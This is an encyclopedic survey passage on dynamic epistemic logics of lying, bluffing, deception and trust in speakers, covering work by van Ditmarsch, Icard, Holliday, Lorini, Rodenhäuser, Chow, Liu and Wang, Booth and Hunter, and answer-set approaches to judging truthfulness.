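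Bill rejects the lie, but it changes his beliefs about Anne. He now considers it possible that she considers it possible that he believed her. If he assumed that she hoped to be believed, he could infer that she has 2, because with 4 she would have known that he had 3 or 5 and would see through the lie in either case. The logic does not represent what Anne wants, so in the model Bill remains uncertain between 2 and 4.

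In another version, Anne first says truthfully that she does not know Bill's number, which tells him that she does not have 0. Bill then lies, "I know your number." He could know it then only if he had 1, so Anne believes him and replies, "I know your number." She is sincere but mistaken. But a sceptical Anne with 4 would have rejected Bill's claim and could not have given this reply. Bill can therefore work out that she has 2, so his earlier claim to know her number is now true.

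### Revising listeners

People sometimes change their minds when contradicted. Van Ditmarsch considers believing everything too strong a reaction, and never accepting contradictory information too weak. His third kind of listener accepts such information and revises earlier beliefs to fit it.

This requires plausibility models, in which each agent ranks the worlds that it cannot rule out. An agent believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible worlds, and knows whatever is true in every world it ranks. An agent with a false belief still ranks the actual world, but below the most plausible ones.

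Listeners also rank events by plausibility. When an outside voice announces φ, they consider it more plausible that φ is true than that it is false. Product update creates the new worlds as before, then ranks them by the plausibility of their events. The old ranking of worlds matters only between new worlds whose events are equally plausible.

Suppose b has not looked but firmly believes that the coin lies tails up, so b ranks t above h. A voice calls "heads". The new worlds are (t, false) and (h, true). Because b finds a true announcement more plausible than a false one, (h, true) now ranks first and b believes heads. b no longer believes tails, so there is no contradiction. (t, false) remains possible, ranked second, and if a voice now calls "tails", b believes tails again.

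Only beliefs can change in this way. If b has ruled out h by looking into the box, calling "heads" cannot put h back into the ranking.

When the speaker is in the model, b ranks truthful announcements highest, bluffs second and lies last, which van Ditmarsch calls about as charitable as a listener can be. In the four-world example, after a says "heads", b ranks (h, truthful) first, the two bluffing worlds next and (t, lying) last. If b learns that the coin is tails up, the most plausible world left is (t′, bluffing), so b concludes that a was bluffing. b concludes that a lied only if b also learns that a had looked.

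The three kinds of listener come apart when an undecided b hears an outside voice call "heads" and then "tails":

| Listener | Believes after "heads" | Believes after "tails" |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | heads | everything |
| Sceptical | heads | heads |
| Revising | heads | tails |

The sceptical listener believes whoever spoke first, and the revising listener believes whoever spoke last. Neither policy is reasonable in general, since a sensible listener would want to know who made each statement. The revising listener behaves like the listeners in the film *The Invention of Lying*, who believe a man every time as he asserts something, denies it and asserts it again. Van Ditmarsch mentions the film and finds their behaviour unrealistic.

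### How the completeness proofs work

Van Ditmarsch derives complete sets of axioms for all of these logics from action model logic, the logic of event models. He applies its general axiom for belief after an event to the events for lying, bluffing or rejected statements to get the axioms for each. With these axioms, as in Plaza's logic, every formula with announcements can be translated into one without them, so completeness carries over from ordinary epistemic logic.

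As in the outside-observer logic, the proof for credulous listeners does not cover KD45. Steiner's system is complete for KD45. Its proof also works by translation, but the translated formula can be exponentially longer than the original.

Describing listeners who revise their beliefs requires a richer language. What b will believe after hearing "heads" depends on how b ranks the remaining worlds, not just on the fact that b believes tails. The logic therefore uses conditional belief, written B_i^χ ψ, which means that i would believe ψ if χ were true. The logicians Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets had given reduction axioms for this language, and van Ditmarsch relies on their result.

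### Deception by doing nothing

An event model can represent some kinds of deception in which nobody says anything false. Baltag (2002), in *A Logic for Suspicious Players*, includes an action in which nothing happens except that an agent starts to believe that something else might be happening. He also lets children cheat in the muddy children puzzle by secretly signalling to their friends. Suppose two of three children are muddy, and a friend signals to one of the muddy children that she is muddy, so she steps forward at once. The other muddy child suspects nothing, infers that she sees no mud on anybody else, and wrongly concludes that he is clean. More suspicious children can use such wrong answers to find the truth faster than in the original puzzle.

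Van Ditmarsch argues that, if everyone knows the rules of the same puzzle, a child who knows she is muddy but does not step forward is lying. This contradicts philosophers who hold that an omission is never a lie.

A story by the logician Raymond Smullyan is harder to fit into a logic of announcements. On 1 April 1925, his brother Emile told him, "I will deceive you as you have never been deceived before." Raymond waited all day, but nothing happened. That night, Emile pointed out that Raymond had expected a deception that never came, and so had been deceived.

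Emile believed his announcement and it came true, so it was neither a lie nor a bluff. A listener who accepted only its literal content would have correctly believed that he was going to be deceived. Icard (2019), in *Lying, Deception and Strategic Omission*, attributes the deception to how Raymond interpreted the announcement. People normally expect a deceiver to do something, so Raymond took Emile to mean that he would play a trick.

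Icard models this with a plausibility ranking of three possibilities: Emile deceives Raymond by an action, he deceives him by doing nothing, or he does not deceive him at all. Raymond changes his mind by radical upgrade. An upgrade with φ, written ⇑φ, moves all worlds where φ is true above all worlds where it is false, and otherwise keeps their order. Raymond's ranking changes as follows:

| Time | Most plausible | Second | Least plausible |
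|---|---|---|---|
| After the announcement | deception by an action | no deception | deception by doing nothing |
| After waiting all day | no deception | deception by doing nothing | deception by an action |
| After Emile's explanation | deception by doing nothing | no deception | deception by an action |

In Icard's definition, Raymond is deceived about ψ if he believes it is false when it is true, or true when it is false. He is therefore deceived twice. During the day he wrongly expects a trick, and when he gives up waiting he wrongly believes there has been no deception.

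Raymond makes the second mistake because he stored only his interpretation of Emile's words. If he had first upgraded with their literal content, he would have ranked both kinds of deception above no deception. After ruling out a trick, he would then have ranked deception by doing nothing highest. This agrees with Icard's comparison of the story to the surprise examination paradox, in which students argue that their teacher cannot give them an announced surprise exam. Icard argues that a perfect reasoner would have seen through Emile's plan before the explanation and not been surprised.

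Raymond lay awake over what seemed to him a paradox. If he had not been deceived, he had not got what he expected, so he had been deceived. If he had been deceived, he had got what he expected, so he had not been deceived. Icard accepts the first argument as valid, but its assumption is false, because Emile had deceived Raymond about the trick. The second argument fails because it shows only that Raymond was not deceived about whether he would be deceived. He could still be deceived about something else, such as how.

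A logic of announcements leaves two parts of the story to the modeller. An update takes a formula as input, so the modeller must first decide whether Emile's sentence means "I will deceive you" or "I will play a trick on you". The modeller must also represent the passing of a day without a trick, which causes Raymond's second false belief. No speaker announces this, so Icard adds an upgrade that he describes as Raymond's reaction rather than Emile's action.

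Icard's analysis also has a gap, because Raymond is the only agent in its language. Deceiving Raymond on ψ by φ means that, after an upgrade with φ, either ψ is true but he disbelieves it, or ψ is false but he believes it. By this definition, an honest weather forecast that Raymond misunderstands also deceives him. Excluding the forecast would require conditions on Emile's beliefs and intentions, like those of Sakama and colleagues. They would probably call Emile's announcement a half-truth.

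### The same reaction to every speaker

In van Ditmarsch's logics, the modeller makes agent b credulous, sceptical or revising by choosing an event model, regardless of what b believes about the speaker. The Kripke model can represent b's belief that one speaker is better informed than another. But the event model fixes b's attitude to speakers' sincerity, and that attitude is the same for all of them. When a sceptical b finds a statement believable, b takes the speaker to be honest, whoever the speaker is.

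Van Ditmarsch notes that agents can detect lies but do not adapt their behaviour afterwards, and suggests keeping a record of past lies as future work. If agent b catches agent a lying about the coin, b will still believe a's next statement, as long as it is believable. The event model does not identify a as the speaker, so b cannot trust a while distrusting an outsider who reports what a believes.

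## Representing trust in the speaker in dynamic epistemic logic (from 2010)

If b is to stop believing a known liar but go on believing other people, the logic must represent b's trust in each speaker. Static logics such as Liau's have a trust operator but no updates, and dynamic epistemic logic has updates but no trust operator. Four difficulties arise in combining them:

1. An announcement has no author. The input to an update is a formula, so b receives the same input whether a says "heads" after looking into the box or a stranger shouts "heads" from the street. Van Ditmarsch's event models do not identify the speaker either.
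2. Every speaker gets the same reaction. Suppose b should believe a and ignore c, a notorious cheat. A modeller can use one event model for a's statements and another for c's, but b's trust then exists only in the modeller's choice. No formula means "b trusts a", so no agent can have a belief about it.
3. Trust depends on the subject and comes in degrees. Agent b may trust a about the coin but not about horse races. If b trusts a more than c, a's "heads" should outweigh c's "tails" in either order. But a sceptical listener sides with the first speaker, and a revising listener with the last.
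4. Agents may disagree about who trusts whom. Suppose b is undecided about the coin and trusts a, but c is unsure about this trust. After a says "heads", c should be unsure whether b believes it. An event model in which b accepts the statement makes c certain that b believes heads, and one in which b ignores it makes c certain that b does not.

### Testimony on the record

*Trust and the Dynamics of Testimony* (Holliday 2010) replaces anonymous announcements with testimony, a public statement by one of the agents in the model. Agent a's testimony that a coin lies heads up carries more information than an announcement that a believes it does, because the testimony also shows that a is willing to say so publicly. If agent b has little trust in a's hunches but knows that a always checks before making a public claim, b would believe the coin lies heads up on hearing a say so, but not on learning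 only that a believes it. Demolombe's distinction between competence and validity is similar.

Holliday adds to a plausibility model a record of what each agent has testified and a ranking, for each listener and each proposition, of groups of agents by authority. The ranking includes the empty group, which serves as a zero point. If b ranks a above the empty group on heads, a's word alone can convince b. If b ranks a level with the empty group, b doesn't treat a's word as evidence, and if b ranks a below it, b treats a's word as evidence for tails.

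An agent has the same authority on a proposition and on its negation, as in Liau's symmetric trust. Holliday admits this can fail. People tend to overrate their own driving, so a listener may believe someone who claims to be a bad driver but not someone who claims to be a good one.

Trust follows from the record and the ranking. In one version of the definition, when a says "heads", b compares the agents on record for heads, now including a, with those on record for tails:

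- If the group for heads has more authority, b trusts a and comes to believe heads.
- If the group for tails has more authority, b comes to believe tails.
- If the groups are level and their authority is not zero, b suspends judgement.

Suppose b ranks a above c, and c above the empty group. If a says "heads" and then c says "tails", b keeps believing heads. If c speaks first, b believes tails until a speaks, then switches to heads. The order doesn't affect b's final belief, because b remembers who said what.

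Holliday uses "distrust" for the case in which b comes to believe the opposite of a's statement. Other authors call this "mistrust" and use "distrust" for merely ignoring a speaker. Holliday's category also includes listeners who respect the speaker but have heard the opposite from a better authority.

### When one agent is unsure whom another trusts

To deal with disagreement about trust, Holliday makes b's reaction depend on what is true at each world. In an example with four worlds, b trusts a on heads at h1 and t1 and ignores a at h2 and t2. The coin lies heads up at h1 and h2 and tails up at t1 and t2. Agent b is aware of its own attitude, so it can tell h1 and t1 from h2 and t2, but it cannot tell heads from tails within either pair. Agent c cannot tell any of the four worlds apart.

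If b upgraded with "heads" everywhere, b would come to believe heads even at h2 and t2. Holliday therefore has b upgrade with a longer formula, where T_ba means that b trusts a and D_ba that b believes the opposite:

(T_ba heads ∧ heads) ∨ (D_ba heads ∧ ¬heads).

Only h1 satisfies the formula, so h1 moves above t1 in b's ranking, while h2 and t2 keep their order. Agent b now believes heads at h1 and t1 but remains undecided at h2 and t2. Since c considers both pairs possible, c does not know whether b believes heads.

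Listeners also presume that speakers are sincere, which requires two upgrades. Agent b first upgrades with "a believes heads" and then, if b trusts a, with "a believes heads, and it is heads". The first upgrade matters if c, a better authority, later says "tails". Agent b should then believe that the coin lies tails up and that a still believes heads. With only the second upgrade, b might find tails-worlds where a believes tails just as plausible as those where a believes heads, and so lose the belief about a. The first upgrade prevents this by ranking the worlds where a believes heads as more plausible than the rest, whichever way the coin lies.

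### How honest speakers can mislead one another

Holliday applies the logic to the epistemic bandwagon, an effect that the philosopher Roy Sorensen described in 1984. In a version with a coin, agent a believes it landed heads, b is undecided and c believes it landed tails. Agent b will believe either of the others, but a and c will each change their mind only if both other agents disagree with them.

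If the agents speak in the order a, b, c, then a says "heads" and convinces b, who also says "heads". Agent c now has two agents disagreeing with it and adopts their belief. If they speak in the order c, b, a, everyone ends up believing tails. When the coin is actually tails up, the first order leaves all three with a false belief, although nobody has lied. A liar could start the same process by speaking first.

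Agent c mistakenly counts a's evidence twice, since b is only repeating what a said. If c knows that b was undecided and that only a had spoken before b, c can infer from b's statement that b trusts a. A more sophisticated c would then give a and b together no more authority than a alone, but Holliday's logic does not represent who influenced whom, and its authority rankings never change.

The logic attributes each statement to a speaker and lets trust vary with the listener, the speaker and the subject. It also allows agents to be unsure whom others trust. Degrees of trust are comparative, so agent b can trust a more than c but not, say, three times as much. Testimony is always public and concerns only plain facts, so no agent can testify about another's beliefs. More important for lying, b comes to believe that a is sincere whenever b considers it possible that a believes the statement.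 Agent b can doubt a's judgement but cannot treat a as a habitual liar.

### Trust and belief with numbers

Lorini, Jiang and Perrussel, in *Trust-based belief change* (2014), add degrees and updates to Liau's logic. Their logic, DL-BT, has a scale from 0 to some maximum, here 5, and the following operators:

- K_i φ: i knows φ.
- B_i^≥α φ: i believes φ with strength at least α.
- T^α_ij φ: i trusts j's judgement on φ with strength α.
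- [*_i^f φ]ψ: after i publicly announces φ, and every agent has revised its beliefs by the policy that f assigns to it, ψ is true.

The subscript of the announcement operator names the speaker. Lorini and colleagues present this as a solution to announcements having no author, although Holliday had named the speaker four years earlier.

Each agent gives every world a number for how exceptional it is, with 0 for the most plausible worlds. The strength of b's belief in heads is the number b gives the least exceptional tails-world that b has not ruled out. A strength of 1 or more counts as belief. If b gives the heads-world 0 and the tails-world 3, b believes heads with strength 3.

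Neighbourhoods represent trust, as in Liau's logic. Agents are aware of whom they trust, and an agent cannot trust anybody on something that the agent knows to be false. So if b has looked into the box and knows that the coin lies tails up, a saying "heads" has no effect on b.

A policy determines how the numbers change when b trusts the speaker. If b does not trust the speaker on the statement, nothing changes under either of the two policies that Lorini and colleagues define. If b trusts the speaker with strength α, the changes are:

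| Policy | Worlds where the statement is true | Worlds where it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | all move down by the same amount, so that the best reaches 0 | move up by α |
| Compensatory | move down by α | move up by α, or stay put if b already believed that the statement was false |

No number can go below 0 or above 5. Suppose b is undecided, trusts a on heads with strength 3, and trusts c with strength 1 on both heads and tails. If a and c both say "heads", b ends up believing heads with strength 4 under either policy.

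Now suppose that a says "heads" and c says "tails". After a's statement, the heads-world has 0 and the tails-world 3. Under the additive policy, c's statement brings the tails-world down to 0 and moves the heads-world up to 1, so b believes tails. Under the compensatory policy, the tails-world goes down from 3 to 2 and the heads-world stays at 0, so b still believes heads, but with strength 2. The results in both orders are:

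| Policy | a says "heads", then c says "tails" | c says "tails", then a says "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | tails, strength 1 | heads, strength 3 |
| Compensatory | heads, strength 2 | undecided |

With the additive policy, the listener always ends up believing the last trusted speaker, however weak the trust. The compensatory policy weighs the speakers against each other, but the result still depends on their order. When c speaks first, the heads-world has value 1 and the tails-world has value 0. Agent a's statement then lowers the heads-world to 0, which uses only one of the three degrees of trust in a. The other two have no effect, because the tails-world keeps its value when b already believed tails.

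This rule is meant to keep at least one world at 0, since b's beliefs would otherwise be inconsistent. Moving the tails-world up by the unused two degrees would also keep the heads-world at 0, and b would then believe heads with strength 2 in both orders.

Under these policies, if a says "heads" twice, b's belief goes from strength 3 to the maximum of 5, even though the repetition adds no new evidence. Adding degrees makes sense for independent sources, but here it also lets a liar become more convincing by repeating the lie.

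Lorini and colleagues give reduction axioms for both policies, and hence a complete set of axioms for the logic. For plain facts, the additive policy has the simple consequence

(T^α_ba φ ∧ ¬B_b φ) → [*_a^f φ]B_b^α φ,

where B_b^α means belief with strength exactly α. A listener who does not yet believe φ comes to believe it exactly as strongly as it trusts the speaker. This does not hold in general for the compensatory policy. Agent b can trust a on heads, hear a say "heads" and go on believing tails, if the earlier belief was strong enough.

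DL-BT represents the author, the subject and the degree of trust. It allows for disagreement about trust, because the numbers at each world depend on whom b trusts there. But the function f is the same at every world, so agents can be unsure whether b trusts a but cannot be unsure which policy b follows.

Listeners also learn nothing about the speaker's state of mind from the announcement. If b does not trust a on heads, b learns nothing from a's statement, not even that a wants to appear to believe heads. Every agent revises its beliefs, including the speaker, so a bluffer who trusts its own judgement on heads comes to believe its own bluff. The modeller can prevent this by stipulating that the bluffer does not trust itself on that subject.

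### Trust as a disposition to change one's mind

*A Matter of Trust* (Rodenhäuser 2014) instead treats trusting a source as having a plan for what to do with its information. Such a plan, called a dynamic attitude, is a function that takes a plausibility ranking and a proposition and returns a new ranking.

To compare some of these attitudes, suppose b is indoors and unsure about both the coin and the weather. Agent b considers dry weather more plausible than rain and, in either weather, tails more plausible than heads. From most to least plausible, b's ranking is tails and dry, heads and dry, tails and rain, heads and rain. A source now says "heads", and later b looks out of the window and sees rain:

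| Attitude to the source | Effect of hearing "heads" | Ranking afterwards | Belief about the coin after seeing rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infallible trust | deletes all tails-worlds | heads-dry, heads-rain | heads |
| Strong trust | moves all heads-worlds above all tails-worlds | heads-dry, heads-rain, tails-dry, tails-rain | heads |
| Minimal trust | moves only the best heads-world to the top | heads-dry, tails-dry, tails-rain, heads-rain | tails |
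| Neutrality | none | tails-dry, heads-dry, tails-rain, heads-rain | tails |
| Opposite of strong trust | moves all tails-worlds above all heads-worlds | tails-dry, tails-rain, heads-dry, heads-rain | tails |

Strong trust is the radical upgrade that Icard used for Raymond Smullyan. Strong and minimal trust both make b believe heads at first, but b keeps that belief after learning about the weather only if the trust was strong, because under minimal trust b promoted heads only for the case in which it was dry. Degrees of trust thus differ in how easily other information can overturn the resulting belief, and no numbers are needed to represent them.

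Neutrality is a form of distrust in which b ignores the source. Rodenhäuser also requires every attitude to have an opposite, under which b responds to "heads" as b would respond to "not heads" under the original attitude. The opposites of the trusting attitudes are forms of mistrust. Another attitude, isolation, is for a source that cannot reach b. Any information from such a source would leave b with no worlds, so in the logic b cannot receive it.

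### The belief that makes a statement redundant

Rodenhäuser also requires that hearing the same proposition twice in a row from the same source have the same effect as hearing it once. This rules out the additive and compensatory policies of DL-BT, under which agent a can strengthen b's belief by repeating "heads".

The requirement applies to propositions, which are fixed sets of worlds, rather than to sentences. Hearing "It is heads, and you don't know it" a second time can have a different effect, because the first hearing changes which worlds make the sentence true.

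Since a second hearing changes nothing, each attitude has a state that it leaves unchanged, its fixed point. For the attitudes in the table, hearing "heads" changes nothing in these states:

- Infallible trust: b already knows that the coin lies heads up.
- Strong trust: b already ranks every heads-world above every tails-world, which Rodenhäuser calls strong belief, or b has ruled out heads.
- Minimal trust: b already believes heads, or has ruled it out.
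- Neutrality: any state.
- Opposite of strong trust: b strongly believes tails, or has ruled it out.

The cases in which b has ruled out heads are included because an upgrade cannot promote worlds that no longer exist. They also keep b's beliefs from becoming contradictory. If b has seen that the coin lies tails up and a source says "heads", strong or minimal trust leaves b's beliefs unchanged, whereas infallible trust would delete b's last world.

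Fixed points can also be used to compare sources. Rodenhäuser borrows an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which someone might learn that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle from a tabloid, a government announcement, an article in *Nature* or their own eyes. Reading the tabloid adds nothing once the person has seen the tigers, but seeing them is still informative after reading the tabloid. Similarly, hearing "heads" from a minimally trusted source is redundant after hearing it from a strongly trusted one, but not the other way round.

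Every dynamic attitude has exactly one fixed point. A state is introspective if agents always know whether they are in it, and Rodenhäuser proves that every introspective state is the fixed point of some attitude. The proof uses artificial attitudes called tests, which keep b's ranking if b is already in the state and delete every world if not. The theorem therefore doesn't show that there is a sensible way to reach each state. In a later chapter, Rodenhäuser looks for the attitude that reaches a given state with the least change, and finds that many of the typical attitudes are the unique best choice.

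Dynamic attitudes remove the assumption that a listener treats all sources alike, and they can also vary by topic. Rodenhäuser mentions a mathematician who is very reliable on mathematics but unreliable on organising daily life, and allows mixtures of attitudes for such sources.

The basic system, however, has only one listener and does not name its sources. Agent b's attitude is a function on rankings, not a fact that holds at some worlds and fails at others, so the system cannot express who believes that b trusts a. Rodenhäuser extends it to several agents who are both sources and listeners, with logics for mutual trust and distrust.

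### A credibility score for each speaker

In the systems described so far, nothing a says changes b's trust in a. Chow (2020), in *Extending Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Express Misinformation*, proposes a logic in which this trust can change.

Chow argues that standard event models have trust built in, because their preconditions guarantee that the content of every event is true. Van Ditmarsch avoids this with separate events for lying and bluffing, but Chow considers such categories ad hoc and wants them to emerge from the model. Chow's events therefore have a purported content, which may be false.

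Listeners first accept this content provisionally. If accepting it makes a listener's beliefs inconsistent, the listener reconsiders and either ignores the statement (the "intolerance" rule) or accepts its negation (the "negation" rule).

Chow proves that the two rules always lead to the same beliefs. The inconsistency arises only if the listener already believed the statement was false, in which case accepting its negation adds nothing. If b has seen tails and a says "heads", b still believes tails under either rule. If b is undecided, b believes a, so the rule of negation does not represent mistrust. In practice, both rules describe a sceptical listener like Steiner's.

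To represent trust, Chow assigns an actor to each event and gives each listener a credibility score for every other agent. The score x can be any real number, and the function 1/(1 + e^−x) turns it into a value between 0 and 1. The listener accepts a statement if the speaker's value reaches the listener's threshold. After the event, the speaker's score goes up by a fixed step if the listener believes the content, and down by the same step if the listener believes its negation.

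Suppose agent b has a threshold of 0.5 and a step of 1, and gives both a and c a score of 0, which corresponds to a value of 0.5. Agent b has secretly seen tails when a says "heads". Since b still believes that the coin is not heads up, a's score falls to −1 and its value to about 0.27. If a now says that it is raining, b does not accept it but would still accept the same statement from c, a distinction that van Ditmarsch's listeners did not make.

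The rule for changing scores works badly for lies, because every successful lie makes the liar more credible. If b is undecided and accepts a's "heads", b now believes it, so a's score rises to 1 and its value to about 0.73. If b later looks into the box and finds tails, a's score does not fall, because an event changes only the score of its own actor.

Chow also acknowledges that a listener who rejects a statement goes back entirely to its earlier beliefs, and so fails to notice that other people may have believed the lie. The logic of misinformation without scores does represent this possibility. Chow offers the trust logic only as a sketch. Its definition of belief after an event needs repair because, as written, it tests whether φ is true after the event, not whether the listener believes φ.

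The system names the speaker, lets b treat speakers differently and has degrees of trust. But a speaker has one score for all subjects, so a lie about the coin also lowers a's credibility on the weather. The scores are the same at every world in the model, and the language has no formula for trust, so agents cannot disagree about who trusts whom.

### Beliefs that depend on trusted data

People and programs often rely on a data source, such as a news feed, rather than on a speaker. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that there had been two explosions in the White House and that Barack Obama was injured. Two minutes later, the S&P 500 share index had lost 0.95 per cent, or 136.5 billion dollars. One trader blamed programs that monitor news sites and trade automatically.

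Jiang, Naumov and Zhang (2025), in *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs*, use this case to introduce a logic in which agents publish data instead of formulas. A data variable, such as the text of a message, can have different values at different worlds. At each world, some variables are trustworthy, meaning that they reflect the facts there. The logic has two main operators:

- [X]φ: φ is true after the publication of the data in X.
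- B^T_X φ: if one trusts the data in T, then the data in X, together with everything already public, lead one to believe φ.

The formula B^T_X φ is true at a world w when φ is true at every world that agrees with w on X and on all public data and in which all the data in T are trustworthy. If T is empty, the operator expresses knowledge from data.

In a coin version of their example, a camera in the box sends a message m, which hackers may have changed:

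| World | Coin | Message m | Is m trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | tails | "tails" | yes |
| w2, actual | tails | "heads" | no |
| w3 | heads | "heads" | yes |

Once m is public, everybody can exclude w1. Those who trust m also exclude w2, where m is not trustworthy. Only w3 remains, so they believe heads. Those who do not trust m consider both w2 and w3 possible and stay undecided. This difference in beliefs depends only on T.

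Before publication, someone who trusts m but has not read it considers w1 and w3 possible, so they do not expect to believe heads afterwards. The hackers have read m, so they can exclude w1. At both w2 and w3, those who trust m will believe heads once it is published. The hackers therefore know in advance whom the message will deceive and about what.

The central axiom, commutativity, connects the two operators:

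[Y]B^T_X φ ↔ B^T_(Y∪X) [Y]φ.

An agent believes φ on the basis of X after Y is published if and only if it already believed, on the basis of X and Y together, that φ would hold after the publication. Like a reduction axiom, this equivalence moves the publication inside the belief. Jiang and colleagues prove that their axioms are complete and give a polynomial-time algorithm for checking a formula in a given model.

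Since every variable has a name, b can trust one source and not another. Trust can also depend on the subject if a's reports about the coin and about horse races are separate variables. However, trust has no degrees, and the listeners have no names. B^T_X describes anyone who has certain data and trusts certain data, so the logic can express what b would believe if b trusted m, but not that c is unsure whether b trusts m.

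Trusting too much can also lead to contradiction. If a second camera reports "tails" and b trusts both, no world is left where both messages are trustworthy, and b believes everything. Jiang and colleagues say that b then needs to change what it trusts, but they deliberately leave open how. They contrast their approach, in which trust determines beliefs, with a logic of group announcements in which agents use their existing beliefs to update the set of agents they trust.

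## Judging a speaker's honesty and revising trust (from 2013)

When two trusted sources contradict each other, a listener must work out which one to stop trusting. One approach treats a speaker's honesty as an unknown fact, like which side the coin landed on, so the listener can learn about it by ruling out worlds. In 2013 the logicians Fenrong Liu and Yanjing Wang built such a logic for Raymond Smullyan's puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A Russian university handout, *Динамическая эпистемическая логика для «Рыцарей» и «Лжецов»* (2017), sets out its definitions.

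### Knights, knaves and bluffers

Liu and Wang define each type of speaker by the condition under which that speaker may say φ:

| Type | May say φ if |
|---|---|
| Knight | φ is true |
| Knave | φ is false |
| Bluffer | (no condition) |
| Subjective knight | the speaker knows that φ is true |
| Subjective knave | the speaker knows that φ is false |
| Gricean knight | the speaker knows that φ is true, and that not everyone in the group knows this |
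| Cautious liar | the speaker knows that φ is false, and that not everyone in the group knows this |

A bluffer here may say anything at all, whereas in van Ditmarsch's logic a bluffer has no opinion on the matter.

Every agent has a type at each world. When agent a says φ, the update deletes the worlds where a's type does not allow a to say φ. The language also has formulas for types, such as "a is a knave", so agents can be unsure of one another's types and talk about them.

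Suppose b has not looked into the box and knows only that a is a knight or a knave. Agent b then considers four worlds possible. If a says "heads", two remain. In one the coin is heads up and a is a knight, and in the other it is tails up and a is a knave. Agent b still doesn't know which side is up or whether a is a knight, but now knows how the two facts are connected. If b then looks into the box and sees tails, b can conclude that a is a knave.

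Some statements settle both questions at once. Suppose a says, "It is heads, and I am a knave":

| World | Is the statement true? | Can a say it? |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, a is a knight | no | no |
| Heads, a is a knave | yes | no |
| Tails, a is a knight | no | no |
| Tails, a is a knave | no | yes |

Only the last world remains, so b learns that the coin is tails up and that a is a knave.

The handout's main puzzle has three islanders. Islander a says b is a knave, b says c is a knave, and c says a and b are both knaves. A traveller who knows nothing about them starts with eight possible worlds. The first statement leaves the four in which a and b are of different types. The second leaves the two in which b and c also differ, so a and c are of the same type. If c were a knight, a would be one too, and c's statement would be false. So b is the only knight.

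Agent b can also get the truth from a without learning a's type, by asking, "If I asked you whether it is heads, would you say yes?" If the coin is heads up, a knight would say yes to the direct question, so he truthfully answers yes. A knave would say no to the direct question, but he lies about that and also answers yes. If the coin is tails up, both answer no. The handout expresses such questions in an extended logic, where an agent can only answer the question somebody has just asked.

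This method fails if a might be a bluffer, because no statement can rule that out. The types are also very rigid. A knave lies to everybody about everything, so once b knows that a is a knave, a's statements are as informative as a knight's. Most real liars tell the truth much of the time, and b would have to guess when they are lying.

### Trusting a source to tell some things apart

A listener can also doubt a speaker's expertise. Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, represent trust by dividing the possible states of the world into groups. The listener trusts the speaker to tell apart states in different groups, but treats the speaker's evidence for one state as equally good evidence for any other state in the same group.

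Booth and Hunter add the trust partition to the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. In that theory, an agent that learns φ believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible states where φ is true. With a trust partition, the agent first adds every state in the same group as a state where φ is true, then picks the most plausible states from this larger set.

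In their example, a doctor examines a patient who is wearing a necklace, and says, "You have a viral infection, and the jewel in your necklace is not a diamond." The patient trusts the doctor to tell sick from well, but not a diamond from glass. The partition therefore has two groups, the two states in which the patient is sick and the two in which the patient is well. At first, the patient considers "well, diamond" most plausible and "sick, no diamond" least plausible, with the other two states level in between. Booth and Hunter calculate the effect of three possible reports:

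| The doctor reports | States where the report is true | States after adding the rest of each group | The patient then believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | both sick states | both sick states | sick, diamond |
| Not a diamond | both states without a diamond | all four | well, diamond |
| Sick, and not a diamond | sick, no diamond | both sick states | sick, diamond |

In the last case, the patient accepts half of the sentence and ignores the other half.

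The method also handles the horse-race example that led Liau to avoid trust arrows. Suppose b trusts a only to tell heads from tails, and a says, "It is heads, or the favourite will win." This sentence is true in some states where the coin is heads and in some where it is tails, so b has to add all the other states and learns nothing. If a says "heads", b believes it, and therefore believes the longer sentence too.

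A listener can trust a speaker on a statement but not on its negation. Booth and Hunter describe a lamp with two batteries that is bright if both work, dim if one works and dark if neither does. You supply one battery, which you believe is good, and an adversary supplies the other and tests the lamp in private. You trust the adversary to tell bright, dim and dark apart, but not to know which battery is dead when the lamp is dim. You should therefore believe the adversary's report "my battery is dead" but not "my battery works", because the adversary may have seen a dim light and blamed your battery. Liau's optional axiom of symmetric trust would rule out this difference.

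However, you would believe "both batteries work", since only a bright lamp fits that report. An adversary who wants you to think that the second battery is good can therefore succeed by claiming that both are, even after seeing a dim light. Booth and Hunter call this manipulability and consider it neither surprising nor undesirable, because trusting someone to draw a distinction means accepting the consequences. But the partition therefore protects a listener only against a source's ignorance. It also cannot represent a known liar, because the states where the report is true always stay in the set, so a report of "heads" can never convince an undecided listener of tails.

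### Checking a statement against the evidence

A listener who knows nothing about a speaker can still compare a statement with other evidence. In *Reasoning about Truthfulness of Agents Using Answer Set Programming*, Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2015) propose judging agents by what they do and what others observe, rather than by what they say. Answer set programming is a kind of logic programming in which a rule can depend on the absence of evidence, so a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. A program called a solver computes the sets of conclusions that the rules support.

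The observer's knowledge consists of:

- dated observations of facts and actions;
- strict rules;
- defaults, which state what is normally the case;
- preferences between defaults;
- descriptions of what each action requires and causes.

When using it, the observer treats the most recent observation of a fact as correct until a later one contradicts it. If two defaults conflict and neither has priority, the observer believes neither conclusion.

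In the main example, John says when we meet him that his family is poor. Later we learn that he attends an expensive college, whose students normally come from rich families. Later still, we learn that he has a scholarship for students in financial need, who normally come from poor families. The verdict on his statement changes as follows:

| Latest evidence | No preference between the defaults | Scholarship default preferred | Trusting observer, no preference |
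|---|---|---|---|
| None | undecided | undecided | true |
| Expensive college | false | false | true until then, now false |
| Scholarship | undecided | true | true |

The trusting observer accepts any statement that the evidence does not contradict.

In 2020, Balduccini, Gelfond and colleagues revised the framework in *An Answer Set Programming Framework for Reasoning about Agents' Beliefs and Truthfulness of Statements* to separate facts from the observer's beliefs. They also added an action to the story, in which John buys a house that only wealthy people can afford. The observer infers that he met the conditions for buying it. This counts as an observation that he is not poor, which overrides the scholarship default and makes the verdict "false" again.

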